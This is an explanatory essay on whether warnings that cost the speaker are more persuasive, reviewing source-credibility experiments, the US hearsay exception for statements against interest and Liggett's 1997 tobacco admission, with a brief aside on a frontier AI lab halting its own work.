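# Are warnings more persuasive when they cost the speaker? The evidence, and what it implies for an AI company that halts its own work

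## What is a warning against the speaker's own interest?

A warning against the speaker's own interest is a claim that something is dangerous, or will end badly, from someone who stands to lose if people believe it. Lawyers have relied for more than two centuries on the idea that such statements deserve more trust. Around 1950, psychologists began to measure how much a speaker's reputation affects how persuasive a message is, and communication researchers and economists have since studied the same problem in other ways.

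Politicians sometimes give warnings against their own interest. In the first US presidential debate of 1996, Bill Clinton attacked the $550 billion tax cut proposed by Bob Dole, the Republican candidate. Clinton cited 500 economists and nine Nobel laureates, and then Senator Alfonse D'Amato. By Clinton's account, D'Amato had warned that Dole could not pay for the cut without taking more out of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans. D'Amato knew no more about budgets than the laureates did, but he co-chaired Dole's campaign and chaired the Senate committee investigating the Clintons' property dealings, so people had little reason to suspect him of doing Clinton a favour.

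A company did something similar the following spring. On 20 March 1997 Liggett Group, a small American cigarette maker, acknowledged that smoking causes cancer and heart disease, that nicotine is addictive and that the industry markets to minors. The Los Angeles Times, in *Tobacco Company Admits Smoking Leads to Cancer*, called the admission unprecedented for a tobacco company. The Independent noted at the time that three years earlier the heads of all the main tobacco firms had denied to Congress, under oath, that smoking was addictive. Liggett's deal with the states suing it also required it to pay up to $25 million and a quarter of its pretax profits every year for 25 years, and to help with lawsuits against other cigarette companies (The New York Times, *Cigarette Maker Admits That Smoking Can Cause Cancer*, 1997).

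The cost of a warning matters because it bears on the speaker's reasons for giving it. Whether cigarettes cause cancer does not depend on what Liggett stood to lose by saying so, but how much a listener should believe Liggett does. Suppose a firm that profits from a scare would issue a warning 90% of the time if its scientists had found a real danger, and 80% of the time if they had found nothing. A listener who starts at even odds and hears the warning should move to about 53%. Now suppose a firm that loses by the same warning would issue it 20% of the time if the danger were real and 1% of the time if it were not. The same listener should move to about 95%. These figures are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence depends on how much likelier the warning is when the speaker believes it than when the speaker does not. A cost increases that difference in likelihood, as a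 ratio, because it deters insincere warnings more than sincere ones.

That reasoning shows only that the speaker believes the claim, and a sincere speaker can still be wrong. Wood (2000), in *Attitude Change*, a review of persuasion research, describes an experiment in which Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel falsely accused people of a careless act while typing data into a computer. Participants who had typed too fast to be sure of their innocence accepted a witness's report and confessed. Over half of them later repeated in conversation that they had done it, and over a third supplied details to match. All of the confessions were false, even though they damaged the people who made them and were often sincere.

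### Interest, surprise, reluctance and action

Source credibility is the extent to which an audience believes that a speaker is in a position to know the truth (expertise) and means to tell it (trustworthiness), a division that goes back to the Yale psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues. Because both are judgments by the audience, the same speaker can be credible to one audience and not to another. An audience may doubt a speaker's expertise because it suspects that his background has distorted what he knows (knowledge bias), or doubt his trustworthiness because it suspects that he knows the truth and has a reason to withhold it (reporting bias). A cost to the speaker mainly reduces doubts about honesty, and it did not give D'Amato expertise in economics, for example.

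A position against interest is a stated view that would harm the speaker if the audience acted on it. If smokers had quit because of Liggett's admission, for example, Liggett would have sold fewer cigarettes. Writers on the subject often conflate this with surprise, which depends on what the audience expected. Researchers call the gain in persuasion when a speaker takes an unexpected side the unexpected-position effect, and it doesn't require the speaker to lose anything. A retired general who calls for a smaller army surprises people but gives up nothing. A position can also be against interest without being surprising. A tobacco company that says today that smoking kills surprises nobody, but it is still speaking against its own sales.

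Reluctant testimony is evidence from a witness who would have preferred the opposite to be true. A mother who tells the police that her son was out on the night of the burglary gives reluctant testimony, though it costs her no money and may not surprise anyone who knows her.

All of this concerns words, which usually hurt the speaker only if somebody believes them, whereas an act can hurt the speaker even if it convinces no one. Liggett would have lost the quarter of its profits that it signed away even if every smoker had ignored the news. Theorists of costly signals have worked out when such a payment should count as evidence. A frontier lab, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, could take a similar loss by halting its own work, either by no longer training new models or by continuing to train them without releasing them.

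Liggett's case also shows how hard it can be to say what a speaker's interest is. According to *1997*, an account from the American television documentary series Frontline, the company's head, Bennett LeBow, was getting desperate for a deal by March 1997. The states wanted the admission and the industry's confidential documents, and LeBow wanted a settlement that would cover all the cases individual smokers had brought. PBS, the network behind the series, recounts that he had settled separately before to keep Liggett alive, because he reckoned that a single state's victory in court would bankrupt it. *Precedent setting tobacco settlement announced*, from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, listed LeBow's public acknowledgement among the terms of the 1997 agreement, so he had in effect made the admission in exchange for the settlement.

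The statement therefore ran against the interests of anyone who sold cigarettes, particularly the larger companies that Liggett had promised to help sue. Liggett itself was so close to bankruptcy that making the statement was probably its best remaining option. Someone who knew all this could still believe the admission, especially because doctors had been saying the same thing for decades. But the harm to Liggett was a weaker reason to believe it than the headlines suggested.

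### The hearsay exception

Courts faced this problem early because they often have to deal with statements from people they cannot question. Hearsay is a statement that someone makes outside the current trial and a party offers to prove what it asserts. American courts normally exclude it because the speaker was not under oath, did not face the jury and was not cross-examined. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception for a "statement against interest".

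The current text, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, sets two main conditions. The speaker must be unavailable, for instance because he has died or refuses to testify despite a court order. The statement must also be one that a reasonable person would have made only if he believed it, because it ran so strongly against his financial or property interests, so undermined his own legal claim, or so exposed him to a lawsuit or prosecution.

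The committee that drafted the rule assumed that people do not say damaging things about themselves without good reason to think them true, according to its note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2013). In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), reproduced by FindLaw, the Supreme Court applied this assumption to "even reasonable people who are not especially honest". The argument is attractive because it does not depend on the speaker's character. In *Higham v. Ridgeway* (1808), an English court accepted a dead midwife's account book as evidence of a child's date of birth. The entry recorded that the family had paid the bill, so by writing it the midwife gave up a claim to money.

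Judges were much slower to trust confessions to crimes. The drafting committee traced this to an old suspicion that a defendant could produce a confession from someone conveniently absent, and that either the confession or its contents might be invented. The committee therefore required corroboration. An amendment that took effect in December 2024 specifies what a court must consider when a statement in a criminal case exposes the speaker to prosecution. The committee note in *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* mentions the confession's timing and spontaneity, the speaker's likely motives, and independent evidence for or against it, such as whether anything places the speaker near the crime. So in these cases, even when a statement is against the speaker's interest, the court must still consider whether it is reliable.

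In *Williamson* the Court read the exception narrowly, so that it covers only the self-damaging parts of a longer statement. On that reasoning, a company that announces that its product is dangerous and that its competitors' products are worse earns extra credibility only for the first claim. The drafting committee also wanted to count statements that would expose the speaker to hatred, ridicule or disgrace, but the rule in force counts only money, property and legal liability, not reputation.

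All this describes how speakers behave, and judges' assumptions about speakers may be a poor guide to what persuades an audience. For example, a witness who lies under oath risks prosecution, which gives listeners a reason to believe sworn testimony. *The Limited Effects of Testimony on Political Persuasion* (Nyhan, 2010) tested whether testimony is in fact more persuasive, in a large number of experiments that included many national surveys. Telling people that a statement came from testimony in court or before Congress rarely made a significant difference to their responses. The penalty in these cases is for lying, not for telling the truth, so the result does not settle whether self-damaging warnings persuade, though it does suggest that nobody should assume the answer.

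### How researchers measure persuasion

To learn whether the speaker matters, researchers have to keep the message fixed and change the name attached to it. In the standard design, they randomly assign participants to speakers. With enough participants, the groups differ on average only in the speaker, so any gap between their later opinions must come from the speaker. In most studies, researchers also ask participants for their opinions beforehand and have them rate the speaker.

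Later studies followed the design of *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness* (Hovland and Weiss, 1951). In what they presented as a general survey, Hovland and Weiss asked students in a Yale history course for their opinions on many topics and their ratings of many publications and authors. Five days later, one of the two came to the class as a guest lecturer and handed out booklets of four short articles, on the sale of antihistamines without prescription, whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, the steel shortage, and the future of cinemas. Each article had a version for and a version against, and either version could name a trusted or a distrusted source. The submarine article named either J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had led the wartime atomic bomb laboratory, or *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper. About 94% of the students rated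 Oppenheimer trustworthy, compared with 1.3% for *Pravda*. The students gave their opinions again right after reading and four weeks later.

Hovland and Weiss counted the share of cases in which a reader moved towards the article's position and subtracted the share in which a reader moved away. The result was 23.0% for the trusted sources and 6.6% for the distrusted ones. Readers answered 3.36 out of four factual questions correctly for the trusted sources and 3.26 for the distrusted ones, so the source's name affected what they accepted but had no detectable effect on what they learned. The main comparison rests on the 61 students who attended all three sessions, out of 223 who took some part. It also cannot separate the effects of expertise and honesty, since Oppenheimer had the advantage over *Pravda* in both. The experiment's method is exemplary, but its results are evidence about credibility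 in general, because none of the sources was arguing against its own interest.

It also shows that trusting a speaker and changing one's mind on the issue are different results. On the future of cinemas, 89% of students rated *Fortune* magazine trustworthy, against 21% for a Hollywood gossip columnist. Yet the columnist moved opinion slightly more, by a net 5 of 30 readers against 4 of 31 for *Fortune*, which is practically a tie. Ratings of the speaker can also reflect what the audience already thought. When the trusted sources wrote the article, 78% of readers who already agreed with its position called the author fair, against 58% of the other readers. If a study finds that people admire a company for its candour, that alone doesn't show whether they now worry more about what the company said.

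Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into a standardised effect size, written *d*. This is the difference between two groups' averages, in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average:

*d* = (average of group 1 − average of group 2) / standard deviation

Suppose 800 people read the same warning about a food additive. Half see it attributed to a rival manufacturer, and half to the company that makes the additive. They then rate their concern from 0 to 100. The averages are 50 for the rival and 54 for the maker, with a standard deviation of 20, so *d* is 4/20, or 0.2. The typical reader of the maker's version is then more concerned than about 58% of those who read the rival's. They also rate the speaker's honesty from 1 to 7, and the averages are 4 for the rival and 5 for the maker, with a standard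 deviation of 1.25, so *d* is 0.8. Measured in standard deviations, the difference in perceived honesty is four times the difference in concern, even though the raw gap is smaller (1 point compared with 4).

A *d* of 0.2 is also easy to miss. A study with 400 people in each group will detect a true effect of that size about four times in five. A study with 30 in each group, roughly what Hovland and Weiss had for a single topic, will usually miss it.

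## Are speakers believed more when they argue against their own interest?

Speakers who argue against their own interest are believed more than speakers who stand to gain from what they say. There is no good evidence that they are believed more than speakers with no stake, and in some experiments they did worse. People often miss this distinction because the best-known experiment on the question had no neutral speaker.

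The effect is also harder to test than credibility in general. Hovland and Weiss could keep an article fixed and replace Oppenheimer's name with *Pravda*'s. But whether a speaker is arguing against his own interest depends on both who he is and what he argues for, so a researcher has to change one or the other to compare the two cases. Two speakers may also differ in how much they know or how likeable they seem, and one argument may be better than the other.

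### The criminal and the prosecutor

In 1966 the social psychologists Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams varied both the speaker and his position in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*. Students read an interview with a man who wanted either stronger or weaker law enforcement. Some read that he was a convicted criminal, and others that he was a prosecutor. The criminal would benefit from lenient courts and suffer under tough ones.

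When the criminal argued for leniency, the students' opinions moved slightly in the opposite direction. When he argued for tougher courts, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor who made the same case. The students may have liked the argument for tougher courts better to begin with, but that would have helped the prosecutor too.

Walster and her colleagues measured what the students thought about the courts, which is a more demanding test than asking whether they found the speaker honest. The experiment shows that a distrusted man can overcome the distrust by arguing against his own interest. It can't show how the criminal would have compared with someone who had nothing to gain or lose, because a prosecutor who wants more power for prosecutors also has a stake.

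It's also unclear how much of his success came from honesty alone. A criminal presumably knows something about what deters criminals. That knowledge can't explain the difference by itself, because he also had it when he argued for leniency, but readers may have relied on it only once they thought he was being honest. If so, arguing against their own interest would help speakers less when they have no special knowledge of the subject.

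Two years later, Gary Koeske and William Crano studied individual statements, some of which fitted the person who supposedly made them and some of which did not. A general admitting that his army has been understating its casualties would be a bad fit. People found statements more believable when they came from an unlikely speaker. The study measured belief in a claim, which is closer to opinion than a rating of the speaker is, though it isn't the same as changing someone's mind on a policy. A statement can also surprise listeners without any loss to the speaker, and Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken later built a theory around what listeners expect.

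### Adding a neutral speaker

In *The Credibility of Reluctant Testimony* (1967), William Arnold and James McCroskey compared reluctant witnesses, who testified against their own interests, with biased witnesses, whose testimony served their interests, and with unbiased ones. People rated the reluctant witnesses as more credible than the biased ones but less credible than the unbiased ones. These are ratings of the speaker, so they don't show whether anyone changed their mind about the issue.

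William Benoit and Kimberly Kennedy studied that question in 1999, again with reluctant, neutral and biased speakers. They worked in a tradition that explains persuasion by the thoughts a message provokes. On this view, listeners are persuaded when they think mostly of reasons to agree rather than objections. Reluctant and neutral speakers were both more persuasive than biased ones, and did not differ significantly from each other. Listeners also found biased speakers less trustworthy than the others, and had more unfavourable thoughts and fewer favourable ones in response to them.

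That pattern suggests that people penalise speakers who have something to gain, and that arguing against one's interest removes the penalty. Suppose, using invented figures, that a neutral speaker moves an audience 8 points on a 100-point scale, a biased one 3 points and a reluctant one 8. A comparison of only the biased and reluctant speakers would correctly show a gain of 5 points, but it would be wrong to conclude that the sacrifice itself persuades people, since the neutral speaker did just as well.

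*The Force of the Argument Source* (Herne, Sipinen and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the earlier work and concluded that reluctant and neutral speakers are more persuasive and more credible than biased ones. It found no robust evidence that reluctant speakers do better than neutral ones, or the reverse. The lack of a significant difference is only weak evidence that the two are equal, because a small advantage for either would be easy to miss. It is clearer that nobody has established a large advantage for reluctant speakers.

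Experiments about politicians have the same gap. In three of them, participants saw a candidate either praise an opponent or do something more self-serving, such as attacking the opponent or praising himself. Praising the opponent made the candidate seem more trustworthy and made participants more willing to consider voting for him, whatever his party. Willingness to vote for someone is a more consequential outcome than a trust rating, but it is still a judgment about the candidate, and the comparison was always with a politician behaving selfishly.

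### A large test in Finland

Herne and colleagues also ran their own experiment with all three kinds of speaker. They surveyed 1,600 Finns, chosen to match the population by age, gender and region, and 225 students. Each person judged two short political arguments, each randomly attributed to a speaker. Some people in the national sample saw the arguments with no speaker.

The table lists each speaker with respondents' average rating of how well the argument served the speaker's interests, from 0 (went strongly against them) to 10 (served them strongly).

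| Argument | Speaker meant to gain | Speaker meant to be neutral | Speaker meant to be reluctant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaken protection against dismissal in small companies | Owner of a small company: 7.8 | Employee of a large company: 6.4 | Employee of a small company: 5.5 |
| Build more wind plants | Head of a company that builds them: 7.9 | Childless middle-aged person: 6.4 | Person living near a loud wind farm: 5.1 |
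| Reduce income differences | Person with a low income: 7.5 | Person with a medium income: 6.2 | Person with a high income: 4.6 |
| Allow more wolf hunting | Person living near a wolf pack: 7.9 | Person living in a town: 5.7 | Member of a wildlife conservation group: 4.3 |
| Limit the number of asylum seekers (students) | MP of the Finns Party: 7.8 | MP of the National Coalition Party: 7.7 | MP of the Green League: 5.6 |
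| Allow more wolf hunting (students) | MP of the Centre Party: 6.9 | MP of the National Coalition Party: 6.6 | MP of the Green League: 4.3 |

Before answering that question, respondents had rated the argument from 0 to 10. To keep respondents' own politics out of the ratings, Herne and her colleagues asked how good people in general would think the argument was, not whether respondents agreed with it. Someone could rate an argument as weak and still support the policy, or the reverse, so the experiment measured the perceived quality of arguments, not changes of opinion.

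Neutral speakers did better than reluctant ones, by 0.45 points in one sample and 0.52 in the other. The reluctant speaker did significantly worse than the neutral one on three of the six individual arguments and significantly better on none. Arguments with no named speaker scored about as well as those from neutral speakers, so a reluctant speaker was probably slightly worse than no named speaker.

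The speakers who stood to gain, however, did about as well as the neutral ones on five of the six arguments. That is odd, because Hans Hoeken and his colleagues had earlier found that arguments convince people less when they come from someone with a vested interest. The one exception in Finland was the argument about asylum seekers, which students rated higher when it came from the National Coalition MP than from the Finns Party MP. But the students thought the argument served both MPs' interests almost equally, so self-interest can't explain the gap. They may have thought less of the Finns Party, a right-wing populist party that opposes immigration.

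One explanation for the odd result is the statistical analysis. The speakers often differed in expertise. The head of a wind company, for example, knows more about wind power than a neighbour of a wind farm. Herne and her colleagues therefore controlled for how credible each respondent found the speaker, a measure that combined ratings of expertise and trustworthiness. But if a vested interest makes speakers less persuasive by making them seem less trustworthy, controlling for trust will remove most of that effect. Standing to gain may well have made speakers less persuasive in a way the published estimates can't show.

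Respondents didn't see the reluctant speakers as very reluctant either. Those speakers' average ratings ranged from 4.3 to 5.6, close to the midpoint of the scale, while the supposedly neutral speakers all averaged above it. So on average, respondents thought the reluctant speakers had roughly no stake and the neutral ones had a little to gain. But respondents disagreed a lot. Ratings of the employee of a small company had a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so some respondents must have thought he was making a real sacrifice and others that he was arguing in his own interest. Only 36% of the people who read that version could later pick out who the speaker was.

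The conflicts were mild partly by choice. Herne and her colleagues wanted speakers who might really say such things, and they gave an environmentalist opposed to wind power as an example of someone too far-fetched to use. That rule is sensible for a survey about ordinary politics, but it excludes the sharpest conflicts between speaker and message, and may have excluded Walster's criminal. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a mild conflict of interest does not make an argument more persuasive, but poor evidence about dramatic conflicts.

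Some respondents did think that an argument went strongly against the speaker's interests, and they tended to rate the speaker as very low in credibility. This is only a correlation, and part of it could come from people who gave low numbers to every question. Still, if speakers who argue against their own interests were believed more than others, these respondents should have rated them as more credible rather than less.

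Herne and her colleagues found that the effect of the speaker was about the same regardless of how interested respondents were in the issue or how much they knew about it. The elaboration likelihood model, a popular theory of persuasion, implies instead that the speaker should matter most to people who don't care enough about an issue to weigh the argument itself.

### Why a reluctant speaker might not beat a neutral one

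In theory, listeners should believe a reluctant speaker more than a neutral one, because the reluctant speaker has a reason to keep quiet, while the neutral one only lacks a reason to mislead. In the invented example from the opening section, a firm that would lose by a warning issues it 20% of the time if the danger is real and 1% of the time if it is not. A listener who starts at even odds and hears the firm's warning becomes about 95% sure the danger is real. If a neutral scientist would issue the warning 60% of the time when the danger is real and 6% of the time when it is not, the same listener would become about 91% sure after hearing it from the scientist.

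The firm's small lead depends on the listener ruling out hidden motives. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the firm has an undisclosed reason to raise the alarm, such as a wish to hurt a competitor, and that a firm with such a reason would issue the warning 90% of the time whether or not the danger were real. The chance of a warning is then 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.27 if there is a danger, and 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.099 if there is none. Her belief in the danger rises only to 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.099), or about 73%. If she is just as suspicious of the neutral scientist, his warning still raises her belief to about 81%, so he is now more persuasive than the firm.

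Suspicion hurts the firm more because sincere warnings from it are rare. Most firms in its position would keep quiet even if they had found a danger, so schemers make up a larger share of those that do speak. The same holds for other reluctant speakers. The less likely they are to say something sincerely, the more plausible another explanation becomes when they say it.

Herne and colleagues suspect that something like this happened to their respondents, who may have guessed that the speakers had reasons they weren't giving. They didn't ask respondents about this, so it remains a guess. But the survey only told people to imagine that, say, a person living near a loud wind farm had made the argument. It didn't explain why such a person would want more wind farms, so respondents had to supply a reason themselves. Herne and colleagues recommend testing what happens when people learn more about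 the speaker. A natural test would compare a reluctant speaker who explains his change of heart with one who doesn't.

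## What must listeners expect of a speaker for the effect to appear?

A speaker gains from arguing against his own interest only if listeners see that interest and expect him to follow it. When he argues for the other side, they need a different explanation, and the obvious one is that the facts convinced him. Most of the experiments support this reasoning, but the kind of expectation matters. People trust a speaker who gives up something of his own, but when he goes against his group instead, they seem to examine his arguments more closely without trusting him more.

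### How listeners explain what someone says

The psychologist Harold Kelley worked out the reasoning around 1970, as part of a theory of how people explain behaviour. A listener asks why a speaker made a claim. The cause could be the speaker (his job or politics, say), the situation (an audience that wants to hear the claim), or the facts. If his job or audience would have led him to make the claim anyway, the listener gives the facts less credit for it, which Kelley called discounting. If they gave him a reason not to make it, the listener gives the facts more credit, because they must have been strong enough to outweigh that reason. Kelley called this augmentation.

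Listeners also discount what a speaker says when nobody is trying to persuade them. Blom (2013), in *Fact or Fiction*, a dissertation on when people believe the news, describes an experiment by Daryl Bem in which students watched a man tell someone that a very dull task was enjoyable. Some students learned that he had been paid $1 to say so, and others $20. Those who heard about the $20 thought he had enjoyed the task less, presumably because the money was enough to explain what he said.

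Eagly, Wood and Chaiken applied the idea to persuasion in the 1970s and distinguished knowledge bias from reporting bias. A listener suspects knowledge bias when she thinks an environmental campaigner has read only his own side's reports, and reporting bias when she thinks a politician is keeping quiet about a polluted river to please an audience of factory workers. She discounts both messages, but she thinks the campaigner is mistaken and the politician is dishonest.

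So a speaker can dispel the suspicion that he is insincere without dispelling the suspicion that his view is biased. An environmentalist who tells the factory workers to clean up their river is evidently saying what he thinks, but he may think it only because of the people he spends time with.

### The lawyer and the river

Eagly, Wood and Chaiken tested both suspicions in 1978 with 355 undergraduates. Wood's master's thesis, *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (1978), which Eagly supervised, describes the set-up. The students read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal at once and risk financial trouble, or change it gradually and risk ruining the river for good. The experimenters described the dispute evenly enough that the students started out neutral.

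The students then read part of a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor. The speech always took the environmental side, but the experimenters varied what the students knew about the lawyer and his listeners. He had previously worked with either industry or environmental interests, and he spoke either to company workers or to a mix of environmentalists and business people who depended on tourism.

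When the lawyer's past or his audience could explain the speech, the students attributed the speech to it and were less persuaded. They thought a lawyer with an environmental past was sincere but biased, and one who told environmentalists what they wanted to hear was insincere. Unlike Walster's criminal, the lawyer always took the same position, which makes the result easier to interpret. But the students had no stake in the town and had never heard of the lawyer, so they had little besides his past and his audience to judge him by.

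The experiment also left open whether the students' reasoning about causes changed their opinions. In the thesis, Wood tried to trace the steps by having 288 women studying psychology read interviews with a student called Jim H. about restricting pornography on campus. Jim always took the side the reader opposed. Two thirds of the readers had first read his strong views for or against unlimited freedom of speech, and the rest knew nothing about his views. A separate group of 79, who never saw his arguments on pornography, rated how likely he was to take a given position. On a 15-point scale, they gave an average of 12.0 to a position that fitted his views on free speech and 4.1 to one that clashed with them, so the expectations were strong.

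Jim was more persuasive when he argued against his known views. Readers then thought that factual evidence had influenced him more and his general outlook less, and they found him less biased but no more sincere. The theory predicts this, because Wood had given readers reason to doubt Jim's knowledge but not his honesty.

Wood then fitted a causal model in which readers' beliefs about why Jim took his position should affect how biased they thought he was, which should affect how far they moved towards him. Among readers whom Jim had surprised, their beliefs about his reasons explained 10% of the variation in how biased they found him. Perceived bias, together with the number of his arguments they could recall, explained 21% of the variation in opinion change. The steps were linked, but only weakly. Surprising readers had a large effect on how they explained Jim's position, a smaller one on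 how biased he seemed, and the smallest on their opinions.

A model like this also can't establish the direction of influence. Readers who were persuaded by Jim may have called him unbiased because they now agreed with him, much as Hovland and Weiss's students called an author fair more often when they already shared the author's position. Wood and Eagly ran a follow-up with hundreds of students, published in 1981, and by Blom's account a speaker was again more persuasive when he went against what his background suggested.

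### Does surprise make people trust more or think harder?

There are two views of what happens when a speaker does something unexpected. One is that listeners take it as a sign of honesty. They assume he has nothing to gain and must be telling the truth, so they don't check his arguments. The other is that surprise makes listeners curious, so they look at the arguments more closely, which should help a speaker with good ones and hurt one without. Researchers can tell the views apart by giving some people strong arguments and others weak ones. The quality of the arguments should matter less than usual if people are relying on the speaker's apparent honesty, and more if they are thinking harder.

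In 1995 Joseph Priester and Richard Petty repeated the lawyer experiment with strong and weak arguments, and the results supported the honesty view. People who enjoy effortful thinking judged the arguments on their merits whoever was speaking. People who don't enjoy it examined the arguments when the lawyer did what they expected, but largely took him at his word when he argued against his interest.

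Gierth and Bromme (2020), in *Beware of vested interests*, found something similar with a harder test. In an online experiment, they showed people a table of results on chocolate milk and memory, with a tweet by a man who claimed the table supported his view. The table supported the opposite view, but readers could see this only by comparing proportions, and most people get puzzles of this kind wrong. A little over half of readers interpreted the table correctly when the man was a lobbyist for a chocolate milk producer and praised chocolate milk, compared with about a third when the same lobbyist argued against it.

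In earlier studies with similar puzzles, between 32% and 41% of people answered correctly without prompting. A third is therefore about normal, so it seems that readers examined the self-serving claim more carefully than usual and gave the claim against interest only the usual scrutiny. But the comparison included only 107 people, and the direction of the claim made no difference when the speaker was a scientist or a spokesman for public health insurance.

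The honesty view has some support, but other research has found that surprises make people think harder. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2001), in *Individual Versus Group Interest Violation*, suspected that the findings differed because of what the speaker was going against. In the earlier experiments, the speaker had always gone against his own interest. A speaker who goes against his group is just as surprising, but people may think him disloyal as well as fair-minded, so his honesty is harder to judge.

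In Petty and colleagues' first experiment, 66 white students read the opening of an essay by Bill Johnston, a Black student, about who should get a university scholarship. Johnston argued for himself, for another finalist, for minority students as a group, or for the children of alumni, a group he didn't belong to. Students were surprised whenever he argued against his own or his group's interest. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated his trustworthiness 1.86 when he recommended the other finalist and 0.83 when he recommended himself. But he scored only 0.87 when he recommended the children of alumni and 1.36 when he recommended minority students, a difference that could easily be chance. Groups this small can miss real differences, but Petty and colleagues repeated the group version with 48 more students, adding a white writer who supported minority students, and found almost identical ratings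 for loyal and disloyal writers (1.38 and 1.42).

The second experiment measured opinions. 288 students read an article proposing that either the writer's own group or the other group receive free tuition in exchange for working for the university. The arguments were strong (the savings would pay for outstanding professors) or weak (they would pay for shrubs and paint). The table gives the students' average support for the programme, from 1 to 9.

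| Readers | Strong arguments, writer backs own group | Strong arguments, writer backs other group | Weak arguments, writer backs own group | Weak arguments, writer backs other group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 5.04 | 5.94 | 4.83 | 4.65 |
| Those who enjoy effortful thinking less | 5.00 | 6.07 | 5.35 | 4.45 |
| Those who enjoy it more | 5.08 | 5.80 | 4.32 | 4.84 |

When the writer backed his own group, the quality of the arguments made almost no difference overall. When he backed the other group, strong arguments did 1.3 points better than weak ones, mostly because the strong arguments gained. Weak arguments did worse only among readers who don't much enjoy thinking. Surprise should affect these readers most, because the others examine arguments anyway.

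So the two views may each be right about different speakers. A cigarette maker who admits that its own product kills loses by saying so, and people may simply believe it. An employee who criticises his industry without obvious loss to himself should expect people to consider his arguments more carefully, so he should bring good evidence. Petty and colleagues never directly compared how closely people read arguments from these two kinds of speaker. They also didn't measure surprise in the experiment that measured opinions, but it is reasonable to infer from the two experiments together that surprise caused the closer reading.

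### What a friend's estimate of a used car is worth

A car buyer expects the seller's friend to talk up the car and adjusts for it. Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, tried to describe this adjustment mathematically.

In four of the five experiments, 121 students judged the value of hypothetical used cars. They saw the car's "blue book" value (a standard price from a published guide), one or two estimates from people who had inspected and driven the car, or both. Each person giving an estimate was a friend of the buyer, the seller or neither, and was an ordinary driver, someone with some training in car repair or an expert mechanic. Some students judged a fair price, while others acted for the buyer or the seller.

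Birnbaum and Stegner found that students behaved as if they corrected each estimate for the person's leaning and then took a weighted average of everything they knew:

price = (*w*₀*s*₀ + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂) / (*w*₀ + *w*₁ + *w*₂)

Here *s*₀ is the value a student would assume with no information, *s*₁ is the blue book value and *s*₂ is the corrected estimate. Each *w* is the weight the student gives to the corresponding value.

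Suppose a car has a blue book value of $550, and an expert mechanic who is a friend of the seller values it at only $400, which hurts the seller. For students who judged a fair price, Birnbaum and Stegner calculated that *s*₀ was $368 with a weight of 0.08, and they set the weight of the blue book value at 1. The students treated the mechanic's $400 as if it were $364, with a weight of 2.77. The model predicts a price of (0.08 × 368 + 1 × 550 + 2.77 × 364) / (0.08 + 1 + 2.77), or about $412. The table gives the same calculation for other people who might say $400.

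| Who says $400 | Students treat it as | Predicted price if he is an expert mechanic | Predicted price if he is an ordinary driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend of the seller | $364 | $412 | $461 |
| Neither | $401 | $428 | $487 |
| Friend of the buyer | $430 | $461 | $493 |

The seller's friend lowers the price most, because students assume that a man who wants to praise the car and still says $400 must think it is worth less. His friendship matters more when he is an expert. The gap between the two friends is about $49 when they are mechanics and $32 when they are ordinary drivers. That pattern was the main reason Birnbaum and Stegner chose this model over two others. In one, people adjust for bias by the same amount whatever the person's expertise, and in the other, expertise makes the bias matter less. The pattern appeared for all three kinds of student judge, and again in a fifth experiment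 with 60 more students.

The model also bears on whether a reluctant speaker can be more persuasive than a neutral one, which the experiments with witnesses and politicians left uncertain. In the example, the reluctant speaker is more persuasive by $16, and the model's typical error is about $10. But students gave the neutral expert more weight, 4.33 against 2.77. If the blue book value is $650 and the estimate is $300, the model predicts a price of $368 when the estimate comes from the seller's friend and $366 when it comes from the neutral expert, a difference well within its typical error. The further a warning departs from everything else the listener knows, the more the neutral expert's extra weight matters. That may be one reason reluctant speakers so rarely do better than neutral ones.

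The effect also didn't depend on students giving extra credit for honesty. They lowered the seller's friend's estimates by roughly the same amount, about $35 to $45 compared with a neutral person's, whether he praised the car or criticised it. Speaking against his friend's interest made him more persuasive only because the usual correction pushed his low estimates even lower. Birnbaum and Stegner also looked for evidence that people give more weight to an estimate because it is unexpected, and called what they found suggestive but by no means conclusive.

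The instructions told students that a seller's friend might be optimistic about the car, so the experiments show how people use such an expectation once they have it, but not how often they form one unprompted.

### When there is nothing to violate

A speaker can't surprise listeners who have no idea which way he leans. Petty and colleagues argue that people must see that the speaker or his group has an interest in the matter, and must expect him to follow it. They suggest that in a culture where people expect self-sacrifice, someone who acts against his own interest would earn no extra trust. They did not test either condition.

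Wood's readers who knew nothing about Jim H. come closest to a test. Beliefs about why Jim took his position significantly predicted how biased he seemed to readers who knew his views, but not to readers who knew nothing about him. That fits the idea that people need to know something about a speaker before this kind of reasoning can affect their judgment. But the opinions of readers who knew nothing about Jim did not differ reliably from those of readers he surprised or readers he did not surprise. Only the surprised and unsurprised readers differed from each other. With about 96 readers in each group, Wood could have missed a small difference, but the pattern is the same as with neutral speakers, and Jim seems to have lost little or no persuasiveness when readers knew of no leaning.

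Listeners can also fail to form an expectation because they don't notice who the speaker is. Only 58% of Gierth and Bromme's 507 participants could say afterwards what the man who wrote the tweet did for a living, and the results above come only from those people. In ordinary reading, much of the audience probably never connects the message with the speaker's interest.

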